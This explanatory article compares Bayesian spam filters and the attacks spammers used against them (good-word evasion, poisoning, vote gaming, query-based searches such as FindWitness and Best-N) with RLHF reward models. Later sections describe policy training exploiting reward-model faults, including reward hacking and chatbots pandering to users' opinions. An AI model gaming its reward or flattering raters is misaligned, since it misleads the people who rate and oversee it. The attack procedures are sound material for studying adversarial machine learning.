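# What two decades of spam filtering show about AI systems trained on human ratings

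## What does a spam filter have in common with an AI system trained on human ratings?

A spam filter sorts incoming email into unwanted bulk mail (spam) and legitimate mail (ham). Since the late 1990s, spam filters have learned the difference largely from examples. When a user reports a message as spam or moves a wrongly blocked message back to the inbox, the filter can use that correction as a new example. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour in a similar way. People compare the chatbot's answers, and its developer trains it to give the kind of answer people prefer. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

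Spam filters and AI systems trained on human ratings both rely on user-feedback loops, in which people judge what a system does and their judgments are used to train it further. Anyone who profits from a wrong judgment can try to exploit such a loop. Spammers have done so for more than two decades, and email engineers have spent as long trying to stop them, so email offers an unusually long record of attacks on systems that learn from their users. That record may hold lessons for these AI systems, though the two kinds of system differ in some ways that matter.

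### The loop around a spam filter

The loop starts when a sender mails a message to many addresses. The filter splits the message into features, mostly words, and computes a score from them. A Bayesian filter, the best-known kind, bases the score on how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. A message that scores above a threshold goes to the spam folder. Blocking legitimate mail is called a false positive, and letting spam through is called a false negative. False positives are usually worse, because most people rarely open the spam folder, and missing a job offer does more harm than seeing an unwanted advertisement.

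The user then corrects the filter, and its operator adds the corrections to the training data and retrains. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a study of the open-source filter SpamBayes by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumes an organisation that retrains on all its users' mail about once a week, because spam and ordinary mail both keep changing.

Finally, the sender adapts. A spammer can open an account with the intended victims' mail provider and send drafts to it until one lands in the inbox. The spammer then sends that version in bulk, users start to report it, and the filter retrains again.

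This last step sets spam apart from most problems in machine learning. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. A weather model can often rely on this assumption because forecasts don't change the weather. But Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that an attacker with some control over the data can easily violate the assumption.

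### The loop around a language model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the rest into two steps: collecting human preferences to train a reward model, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule that picks an action, which here is a whole answer. The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and raters pick the best. Many raters are contractors who follow detailed written instructions. Others are ordinary users. A chatbot may show them two answers side by side and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer, though products differ in whether they use those clicks for training. Another AI model can also do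 the rating. As Lambert notes, the answer a rater picks need not be correct, only better than the alternatives.

Nobody could afford to have people rate every answer a policy produces during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, faced the same difficulty with video games and simulated robots, where a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the choices. That second network is the reward model. In the version for language models it gives each answer a single number, r, and the numbers have to account for people's choices through this formula:

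P(rater prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

If the two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. People make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however far apart the scores are.

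Now the policy produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, so developers commonly hold the policy near its starting point. In simplified form, the training goal is:

maximise: average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The smaller β is, the further training can move the policy for a slightly higher score.

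Developers can then repeat the process by collecting new comparisons, training a new reward model and training the policy further. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle. Like the filter's weekly retraining, it keeps the training data current. Old comparisons describe answers the policy may no longer give, much as last year's reports describe spam that nobody sends any more. Different models also write differently, so Lambert stresses the value of comparisons that come from the current family of models.

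| | Email | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Item under judgment | A message | An answer |
| Who or what produces it | The sender | The policy |
| People who judge | Recipients | Raters |
| Model that learns from their judgments | The filter | The reward model |
| How the producer changes | The sender rewrites messages that fail to get through | Training makes high-scoring answers more probable |

A spam filter resembles an AI system's reward model more closely than it resembles the chatbot. Both the filter and the reward model use a limited set of human judgments to automatically judge items that no human has looked at. The chatbot is in the spammer's position because it produces the items being judged.

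Human ratings are one of several things used to train current models. Lambert lists RLHF alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it trains on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. Ratings matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to write as rules.

They also depend on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most recipients recognise an advertisement for pills at a glance, but a rater comparing two long legal analyses may be unable to tell which is sounder. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work correctly when it is too hard or too plentiful to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight, whereas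 *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at the task. One proposed method is debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question and a human judge decides.

### Four points of attack

Someone who wants a wrong verdict can tamper with four things. The most obvious is the item being judged. A spammer writes "fr3e" for "free", or pastes friendly chat below the advertisement, without changing the filter itself. Both tricks are evasion attacks. The second, which pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail, is called a good-word attack.

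A poisoning attack targets the training data instead. The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary office words, users correctly report them as spam, and after retraining the filter counts those words as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues explain that it can be easy to get such mail into the training data. If the operator trains on all mail, it is included automatically. If people label the training set by hand, it is included and correctly labeled as spam. Even an operator who trains only on the filter's mistakes is vulnerable, because the attacker may be able to design messages that the current filter misclassifies.

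A spammer who controls a few hundred accounts can mail an advertisement to all of them and click "not spam" in each. This tactic, vote gaming, works best where one user's click affects other users' mail.

The remaining target is the judge's belief. A forged bank notice may be so convincing that the recipient moves it out of the spam folder and marks it as legitimate. The equivalent in RLHF is a fluent, confident but wrong answer that a rater prefers to a correct one.

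The last three all reach the system through its training, but their labels differ. The office-word messages are labelled correctly, and the damage comes from their content. The votes from the spammer's own accounts are deliberately false. The bank notice is also labelled wrongly, but in good faith, so a defence that looks for dishonest voters will not catch it.

### The Berkeley classification

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes. Its running example is software that detects network intrusions, and the group later restated the scheme for spam.

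The first axis is influence. In a causative attack, the attacker changes what the system learns by controlling some of its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for errors the trained system already makes, for instance by sending it test messages.

The second is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system as a false negative. An availability attack stops the system from doing its job for legitimate users. In 2006 the group used this term for attacks that cause so many false negatives and false positives that the system becomes effectively unusable. By 2010 they used it mainly for attacks that cause false positives, which in email means legitimate messages that never arrive. The later definition is easier to apply to a spam filter.

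The third axis is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks that concern one message or a small set to indiscriminate attacks that concern a broad class.

The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations. Barreno and colleagues (2010) illustrate them with invented cases. In their example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur treats the two as identical. If it learns the harmless message as legitimate, the spam has a better chance of getting through. The filter must retrain before the spam campaign begins, and words that strongly indicate spam would be harder to make look legitimate this way.

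The office-word trick described above is a causative availability attack. Its indiscriminate form makes the filter block so much ordinary mail that the victim turns the filter off. Nelson and colleagues describe a targeted form, in which a contractor bidding for a job sends the client spam containing the names of rival firms, their products and their staff, so that the client's filter will block the rivals' bids.

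Disguising a message is an exploratory integrity attack, and spammers can only take it so far because a heavily garbled advertisement sells less. In an exploratory availability attack, the spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing, and the resulting bounces, out-of-office notices and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this type on the learning part of a system, and suspected that an attacker who can't influence training has better ways to cause a breakdown.

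Later writers extended the scheme without replacing it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) includes a third kind of violation, against privacy, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, still sorts attacks into causative and exploratory.

Of the four points of attack, evasion is exploratory, while poisoning and vote gaming are causative. Deceiving the judge also counts as causative because it changes the training data, but it fits the category less well. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way to get true labels, such as manual classification. That is reasonable for a laboratory test of a filter, but it rules out this kind of attack where the only source of labels is the people the attacker is trying to fool.

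### The outsider and the system in training

The 2010 paper also describes attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure. The attacker chooses how to produce the items that the trained classifier will face, often with some knowledge of that classifier, and in the causative version also chooses how to produce training data. RLHF has much the same structure, with the policy in the attacker's place. Policy training searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and it can find some that do not deserve their scores. In the Berkeley terms, this resembles an unintended exploratory integrity attack. Once raters judge the new answers and the reward model is retrained on those ratings, the attack can become causative too.

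A spammer is an outsider whom the mail provider did not create and does not want, and the provider has every reason to keep the filter's scores secret. In RLHF, the developer builds the policy, scores thousands of its answers and adjusts it towards whatever scored well, so the system being judged is also the one being trained. This can go wrong even if the system has no motive to cheat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, notes that training a chatbot to say things that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring.

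The developer also has powers that no mail provider ever had over a spammer. It can raise β, stop the training run, return to an earlier version of the policy, or read the answers before any customer does. RLHF also faces outsiders, because anyone who can submit ratings can submit false ones. People who do this resemble spammers fairly closely. The policy resembles them less, since the pressure on the reward model comes from the developer's own training process.

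## How does a Bayesian filter learn from its users' labels?

Early filters mostly used hand-written rules, such as "block any message whose subject line is all capitals". In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that such rules need skilled users and constant retuning as spam changes. Rules also tend to give only a yes or no. A filter that estimates the probability that a message is spam can limit false positives by blocking only the messages it rates as almost certain to be spam.

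Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on 1,538 messages that people had already sorted, then tested it on 251 that arrived later. The filter used the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail, and it classified a message as junk only if it computed a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk. After the researchers added about 35 phrases (such as "only $") and 20 other features (such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu), it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail. The percentages imply that the test contained only about 76 legitimate messages, which makes the perfect score on legitimate mail less impressive.

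Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin presented a similar filter at the same 1998 workshop. It caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, too much for most people to accept. In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham published the version that later open-source filters built on.

### Graham's algorithm

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes six months spent writing rules before trying statistics. Blocking every message with the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam and only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

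The statistical filter starts from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It splits each message, including the headers and the formatting code, into tokens, which are mostly words. It then gives each token a spam probability:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Here b and g are the numbers of times the token occurs in the spam and in the legitimate mail. B and G are the numbers of messages in the two collections, and the filter caps each ratio at 1. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones. Then b/B is 0.05, 2g/G is 0.005, and p is about 0.91. Graham doubled the legitimate counts to make false positives rarer. Without the doubling, p would be about 0.95.

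A word that occurs only in spam would get a probability of 1, and a single such word would get a message classified as spam, whatever else it contained. Graham therefore kept every probability between .01 and .99. The filter gives a token a probability of .4 if it is new or if its count in spam plus twice its count in legitimate mail is below 5. Graham reasoned that spam uses a familiar vocabulary, so a new word is probably fairly innocent.

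When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from .5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)]

If P is above .9, the filter treats the message as spam. Graham's example has just two words, "sex" at .97 and "sexy" at .99. The top of the fraction is .97 × .99 = .9603. The bottom adds .03 × .01 = .0003, for a total of .9606, so P is 99.97%.

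### A sum of word weights

The formula looks less mysterious in terms of odds. Dividing P by 1 − P and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₅, where w = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Each word now has a weight. A word with a spam probability of .5 has a weight of 0, a word at .99 has a weight of +4.6, and a word at .01 has a weight of −4.6. The filter adds up the weights of fifteen words and checks whether the total exceeds 2.2, which is equivalent to the .9 probability threshold.

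Other naive Bayes filters work in much the same way. In general form the score is:

ln[P(spam)/P(ham)] + the sum over features of ln[P(feature | spam)/P(feature | ham)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Graham left it out because the proportion of spam fluctuated from hour to hour. Omitting it amounts to assuming that half of all mail is spam. On this scale, the 99.9% threshold of Sahami and colleagues is 6.9.

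The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within spam or within legitimate mail, the presence of one word does not affect the probability of another. This is false of "sex" and "sexy". The filter counts overlapping evidence as separate, so its probabilities are too extreme. That may be part of why Graham found so few messages in the middle of the range, and why the exact threshold hardly mattered.

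One borderline spam in Graham's article shows how the sum works. Its fifteen words include "madam", "promotion" and "republic" at .99 each, but also "shortest", "mandatory" and "sorry", which were far more common in Graham's legitimate mail than in spam. The seven spam-like words add up to 21.5 and the eight innocent ones to −19.3, so the total is just over 2.2 and P is .9027. If the sender had replaced "valuable" with a neutral word, the total would have fallen to 0.7 and the message would have reached the inbox. Adding innocent words also lowers the total, which makes good-word attacks possible.

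### What a single label changes

Graham proposed giving users two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Messages deleted as spam go into the spam collection and everything else goes into the legitimate one, so users label a message as legitimate by not deleting it as spam.

Suppose spammers start writing "fr3e". At first the filter has no count for the word, so it assigns a spam probability of .4, which gives a weight of −0.4. Once the word has occurred five times in the spam collection and never in the legitimate one, the probability rises to .99 and the weight to +4.6. Graham counts occurrences, not messages, so one reported message that repeats the word five times is enough. The misspelling is then stronger evidence of spam than "free", which also appears in legitimate mail.

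This is fast but crude, because the filter goes straight from ignoring a word to near-certainty about it. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed a smoother rule. It counts the messages that contain a word, not the occurrences, and drops the doubling. It then blends the observed probability p with a prior guess:

f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

In this formula, n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the guess for a word that hasn't appeared in training, and s is the strength of that guess. Robinson suggests starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1.

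The rule comes from the standard Bayesian treatment of a coin that may be biased. Each message containing the word is a toss, and a spam message counts as heads. The prior guess acts like s earlier tosses, with a share x of them heads. After n real tosses with n·p heads, the expected chance of heads on the next toss is f. The table compares the two rules for a new word that appears once in each of several spam messages and never in legitimate mail.

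| Spam messages containing the word | Graham's rule | Robinson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .40 | .50 |
| 1 | .40 | .75 |
| 4 | .40 | .90 |
| 5 | .99 | .92 |
| 50 | .99 | .99 |

With Robinson's rule even the first report changes the score, and no single report changes it drastically.

### SpamBayes and the "unsure" band

Robinson also replaced the way the filter combines words, borrowing a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. SpamBayes uses this method. As Nelson and colleagues write it out, the filter computes two quantities and a final score I:

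H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln f)

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

n is the number of words used, and χ²₂ₙ( ) is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom falls below the value in brackets. If the f values were independent, random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, −2 Σ ln f would follow that chi-square distribution. Several words with f near 0 make the sum much larger than chance would, which pushes H towards 0. So a small H is strong evidence that the message is legitimate, and a small S that it is spam.

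An ordinary legitimate message has H near 0 and S near 1, so I is near 0. For ordinary spam, I is near 1. Graham's formula and Fisher's method give different results for a message with strong evidence both ways, such as Robinson's example of a friend forwarding spam to discuss it. Suppose the message has seven words at .99 and five at .01, and the rest are neutral. In Graham's formula, five of the spam words cancel the five innocent ones, and the remaining two give odds of 9,801 to 1, or 99.99% spam. In Fisher's method, H is about .004 and S about .00001, so I is .502, almost exactly in the middle.

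SpamBayes uses at most 150 words per message and skips words with spam probabilities between .4 and .6. By default, it labels a message ham if its score, I, is at most .15, spam if I is above .9, and "unsure" in between. Robinson reports that people who examined messages with middling scores tended to agree that the messages belonged in the middle. In the projects' tests, the Fisher method also matched human judgment more consistently than naive Bayes did, though Robinson did not know whether the method's handling of dependent words was the reason.

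Someone still has to read the messages in the unsure band, so a filter that put every message there would save its user no time.

### One person's mailbox

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages per 1,000, with no false positives, a better result than Pantel and Lin's. In a follow-up, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) suggested that the gap arose because Pantel and Lin had trained on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, ignored the headers and did nothing to favour legitimate mail.

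Graham's figures are still weak evidence about how well such a filter would work for anyone else, because they came from Graham's own mail. That mail was full of words like "Lisp", a programming language that no spammer mentioned, so any message containing it was almost certainly legitimate. A person whose real mail includes sales offers and newsletters has no word that identifies it so reliably. *Plan for Spam FAQ* mentions similar results for one other person, which doesn't add much. Graham also set the doubling, the .4 and the limits of .01 and .99 by trial and error, so the filter may have fitted that mailbox unusually well.

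The clean record on false positives was also less informative than it looked. Graham had about 4,000 legitimate messages at the time, and a filter that blocked 0.075% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on that many. By January 2003 he had found five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, after setting aside some debatable cases, and he warned that this number wasn't trustworthy either. One of the five was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, which the filter blocked because Graham had improved it to count "FREE" and "free" as different tokens.

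### Tests with perfect feedback

Better evidence came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes a test of 53 filters on 318,482 messages. The organisers gave each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter classified the message as spam or legitimate, then immediately received the correct answer to learn from. The test therefore simulated a user who reports every error immediately and never mislabels a message.

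The test used three private mailboxes, belonging to people the organisers called Mr. X, S. B. and T. M., and a public collection that mixed email from the bankrupt energy company Enron with recent spam. The organisers altered the spam to look as if it had been sent to Enron staff. Each cell below gives the percentage of legitimate mail blocked, then the percentage of spam missed.

| Filter | Public collection | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
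|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression filter (Jozef Stefan Institute) | 0.23 / 0.95 | 1.52 / 0.34 | 0.16 / 11.74 | 0.36 / 3.43 |
| SpamAssassin, Bayesian part only | 0.25 / 1.29 | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 25.68 | 0.33 / 6.00 |
| SpamBayes | 0.26 / 4.10 | 0.28 / 2.55 | 0.14 / 27.48 | 0.25 / 8.25 |
| Bogofilter | 0.01 / 10.47 | 0.08 / 6.51 | 0.00 / 73.03 | 0.11 / 18.41 |

The last three filters use essentially the same learning method and differ mainly in how they split up messages. Their results differ partly because they use different thresholds for separating spam from ham. Bogofilter blocked almost no legitimate mail but missed far more spam. SpamBayes had to classify every message as spam or ham, so it couldn't mark any as unsure.

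The differences between mailboxes are even larger. SpamBayes missed about 3% of Mr. X's spam and 27% of S. B.'s. This may be partly because the filters had much less to learn from in S. B.'s mailbox, which had received only 775 spam messages, against Mr. X's 40,048. Testing SpamBayes on just one of these mailboxes would have given a badly misleading idea of how it did on the other.

To compare filters fairly, the organisers worked out how much spam each would miss if its threshold were set to block 0.1% of legitimate mail. Every filter missed at least 1.78% of the spam on each of the four collections. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the best filter on the public collection missed 9.89% of spam when it blocked 0.01% of legitimate mail. Graham's rate of under 0.5% of spam missed, with almost no false positives, looks exceptional beside these results.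 Cormack and Lynam concluded that content-based filters "can be quite effective, but not a panacea".

The best overall performer, the Jozef Stefan Institute's entry, used data-compression models instead of word counts. These models predict text character by character, and the filter classified each message by whether it looked more like past spam or past legitimate mail. The filters also learned quickly enough that early mistakes did not dominate their error totals, even though they began without a separate set of training messages.

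A year later the organisers delayed the correct labels, since real users read their mail in batches. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) measured the chance that a filter would score a randomly chosen spam message as less spam-like than a randomly chosen legitimate one. For OSBF-Lua, arguably the best filter that year, a delay on the order of 1,000 messages raised this chance from 0.054% to 0.167% on the public English mail. The labels were still correct, but they came too late to help the filter with the messages in between.

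Another 2006 test let filters select which messages to have labeled. An entry from Humboldt University in Berlin selected the ones that were hardest for it to classify. It did very well with few labels, but this strategy reduced its performance somewhat when labels were plentiful.

### Why Graham expected filters to keep up

Graham compared earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that only breed resistant insects, and gave three main reasons to expect better from Bayesian filters.

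A Bayesian filter adapts to new spam by updating its word counts as users label more mail. A new spelling helps a spammer for a few days at most, until users' reports lead the filter to treat it as evidence of spam. With hand-written rules, a programmer would have to notice the change first.

Graham also wanted every user to have a separate filter, trained on that user's own mail. A spammer can download a standard filter and adjust a message until it passes, but can't do this with thousands of filters that have different word weights, because each small change would need another test mailing. This argument doesn't apply when an organisation trains one filter on everyone's mail, as in the case Nelson and colleagues assume, because the spammer then has a single target.

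The third reason was that spam has to sell something. To get past a Bayesian filter reliably, a message would have to look like the recipient's ordinary mail, and few people's ordinary mail is made up of sales pitches. Its headers would also have to look legitimate, which Graham guessed would be even harder. A spammer could tone down the pitch, but fewer people would reply. Graham put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, so spammers had few customers to lose. If filters got good enough, sending spam would stop being profitable. The argument is weaker for fraud, since a forged bank notice works because it resembles mail the recipient expects.

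Graham predicted that future spam would say "Hey there. Thought you should check out the following:" followed by a link, leaving a filter almost nothing to count except the web address. One such message got past Graham's filter within months. The sender claimed to have finished a homepage and asked Graham to look at it, but the link led to an advertisement for a pornographic site. Graham wasn't very worried, reasoning that if such messages drew many replies, every spammer would already be sending them. But Graham also conceded in the 2003 follow-up that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters, and did not know what would happen when they did.

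In 2006 the forecast still looked sound. Cormack found that the new test mail was no harder to filter than the previous year's and that the best and median filters had improved. But the organisers had fixed the sequence of messages in advance, so no spammer could react to the filters being tested.

Two years later, Jonathan Zdziarski, who wrote the open-source filter DSPAM, was more pessimistic. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), he wrote that filter authors had believed Bayesian filters would do the work of fighting spam for them, but that work had become a cat-and-mouse game between them and the spammers. New labels change the weights of tokens but not how the filter splits a message into tokens, which Graham had kept revising by hand. Zdziarski proposed that the filter should learn this step too.

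## How did spammers disguise messages from a filter they could not inspect?

A Bayesian filter adds up evidence from the words in a message, so a spammer can get past it by using fewer spam-like words or by adding innocent ones. Adding words is easier because it leaves the sales pitch unchanged.

A spam message with only three words that Graham's filter counts, each with a spam probability of .99, has a combined probability of .999999. Suppose the spammer adds good words, each with a probability of .01, which cancels one word at .99. One good word brings the total to .9999, two bring it to .99, and three bring it to .5. Graham's filter blocks only messages above .9, so the third good word gets the spam through. A fourth would bring the total down to .01.

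One spam message in Graham's 2002 article got through this way by accident. The fifteen words used to score it included "perl", "python" and "morris", each with a spam probability of .01, because Graham worked on programming languages and had a friend called Morris. For most people those words would have been neutral. To do this deliberately, a spammer would need to know which words a particular filter treats as good, but the filter's word counts are stored on the recipient's computer or the mail provider's servers, where the spammer can't see them.

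### Random words and common words

By 2003 spammers were adding random dictionary words, or passages from books and news articles, to their messages. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that neither trick worked very well. Most of the random words had never occurred in Graham's mail, so the filter gave them a nearly neutral spam probability of .4. The book passages resembled neither spam nor Graham's mail. Misspellings made things worse for the spammer, since "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" had one of .9998.

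In 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks he had tried on POPFile, the open-source filter he wrote. His 2006 Virus Bulletin article, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, calls both attacks poisoning, but they are evasion attacks because they don't alter the filter's training. Adding random words to a short spam message without any feedback got only 0.04% of the messages delivered.

The other attack used feedback from web bugs, tiny images on a remote server that load when someone opens a message and so reveal that it arrived. Graham-Cumming put one in each message and, whenever a message got through, trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in it. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He considered the attack impractical, since few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one person.

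A programmer on a Python mailing list suggested an easier method, taking words from the recipient's web pages and public posts. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied in *spam classification breaker* that this also worked, though less well. The filter treated about 40% of the uncommon words found near Graham-Cumming's email address online as "pure ham".

Also in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested words that are common in everyone's English. They took one very short spam message, added between 10 and 400 words, and made 1,000 versions at each length. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words without the spam-like ones. SpamBayes, which they had trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, labelled this many of the 1,000 versions as ham:

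| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words | Common words, after training on the original spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 943 | 735 |
| 200 | 269 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding just 50 common words moved 984 of the 1,000 versions into the "unsure" band. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version, and adding common words tended to raise a message's spam score. CRM114 scores sequences of words, and Wittel and Wu suspected that the added text happened to contain sequences the filter had learned as signs of spam.

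Wittel and Wu used only one message and two filters, so their numbers may not hold for other spam. It is also unclear why dictionary words eventually beat SpamBayes but not POPFile. Wittel and Wu suggested that differences in the training mail or in how the filters compute scores might explain this.

### Word lists made without any feedback

Lowd, of the University of Washington, and Meek, of Microsoft Research, reported a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* in 2005. They trained filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers who used Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They then tested the filters on 10,000 later messages to other users. Each filter served all users, because no single user had labelled enough mail to train a personal one.

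They compared naive Bayes with maximum entropy (maxent), a form of logistic regression. Maxent also adds up word weights, but it adjusts them together to best predict the labels instead of computing each one separately. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maxent let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek attributed part of their filters' high false positive rate, 10%, to users who had mislabelled messages or disagreed about what counts as spam. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to fool. Working filters are designed for far lower rates still, so the experiment may understate how vulnerable working filters were.

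To measure an attack, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding any set of words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get half of the blocked spam through. They used this scale to estimate how many words a spammer would need to add if they couldn't send test messages first.

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because the words had a positive average weight, meaning the filter counted them as evidence of spam. Adding 132 of them would have pushed the median spam message twice as far above the naive Bayes threshold. Most email was already spam by then, and much of that spam contained random words, so filters trained on users' labels had learned to associate such words with spam. Earlier use of the trick therefore made it fail for spammers who tried it later.

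Adding common words worked better but still wasn't practical. Lowd and Meek took the most common words in news articles, written English, spoken English and online discussions. A spammer would have needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to disguise a message, depending on the source and the filter. Common words appear in spam too, so each one helps only a little.

Lowd and Meek got the best word lists by ranking words by their frequency in ordinary English relative to a public spam archive. Legitimate email is hard for a spammer to collect, but news articles and spam are both easy to find. Adding 112 of these words was enough to get spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 were enough for a maxent filter. Naive Bayes computes its weights from a very similar ratio, so the spammer is in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public text.

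But these two numbers are the best results from four sources of English. The 112 words that worked against naive Bayes came from news articles, but a list from the same articles needed 735 words to work against maxent. A spammer with no feedback would not know which source to use.

### What test messages are worth

A spammer with an account at the victims' mail provider can send test messages to it and see where they land. Graham-Cumming's random search wasted most of its messages, because a blocked message might be just above the threshold or far above it, and the sender can't tell which. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first finding a message right next to the threshold, with a procedure called FindWitness:

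1. Start with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
2. Remove words from the accepted message one at a time, choosing words that the blocked message lacks, and test the result after each change.
3. When no such words are left, add words from the blocked message one at a time, again testing after each change.
4. Stop as soon as the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word, and the filter accepts one and blocks the other.

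A second procedure, First-N, adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked version. If the filter now accepts the message, the word is good. The search stops after finding n good words. It can fail if the word that separates the two versions has a very large weight, because the blocked version may then be too far above the threshold for any other word to bring it below. The spammer then starts again from a different pair of messages.

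Best-N looks for the strongest good words by testing them against spam-like words. To find spam-like words, it adds dictionary words to the barely accepted version of the message and notes which ones get it blocked. It then adds one of these words to the barely blocked version and tries adding each good word as well. Any good word that gets this message accepted must outweigh the spam-like word.

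If there are too few of these strong words to complete the list, Best-N keeps them all and looks for the rest among the weaker ones. Otherwise it drops the weaker ones. It repeats this with new counterweights until the list is complete. If ten counterweights in a row make no difference, it fills the rest of the list at random from the remaining candidates.

The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, and the average number of test messages needed to find those words.

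| Method | Words, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words, maxent | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing English with spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The first few thousand test messages help the spammer far more than the rest. Against maxent, 4,262 test messages reduce the number of words the spammer has to add to each spam message by 129, while another 64,725 reduce it by only 11 more. First-N often needed fewer test messages than its average. In over 60% of runs, it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages.

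The search is more worthwhile when the filter protects more people. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's case for giving every user a separate filter.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies a spammer who wants to get a particular message past a filter with as few changes as possible. The spammer starts with a message the filter accepts, whose differences from the intended spam count as the changes. The spammer then undoes a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter would still accept the result. When neither step is possible, the message has fewer than twice as many changes as the best disguise, meaning the one with the fewest changes. Otherwise, some change in the best disguise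 would help the message past the filter at least as much as the two weakest changes in the spammer's version combined, so the spammer could still replace those two with it.

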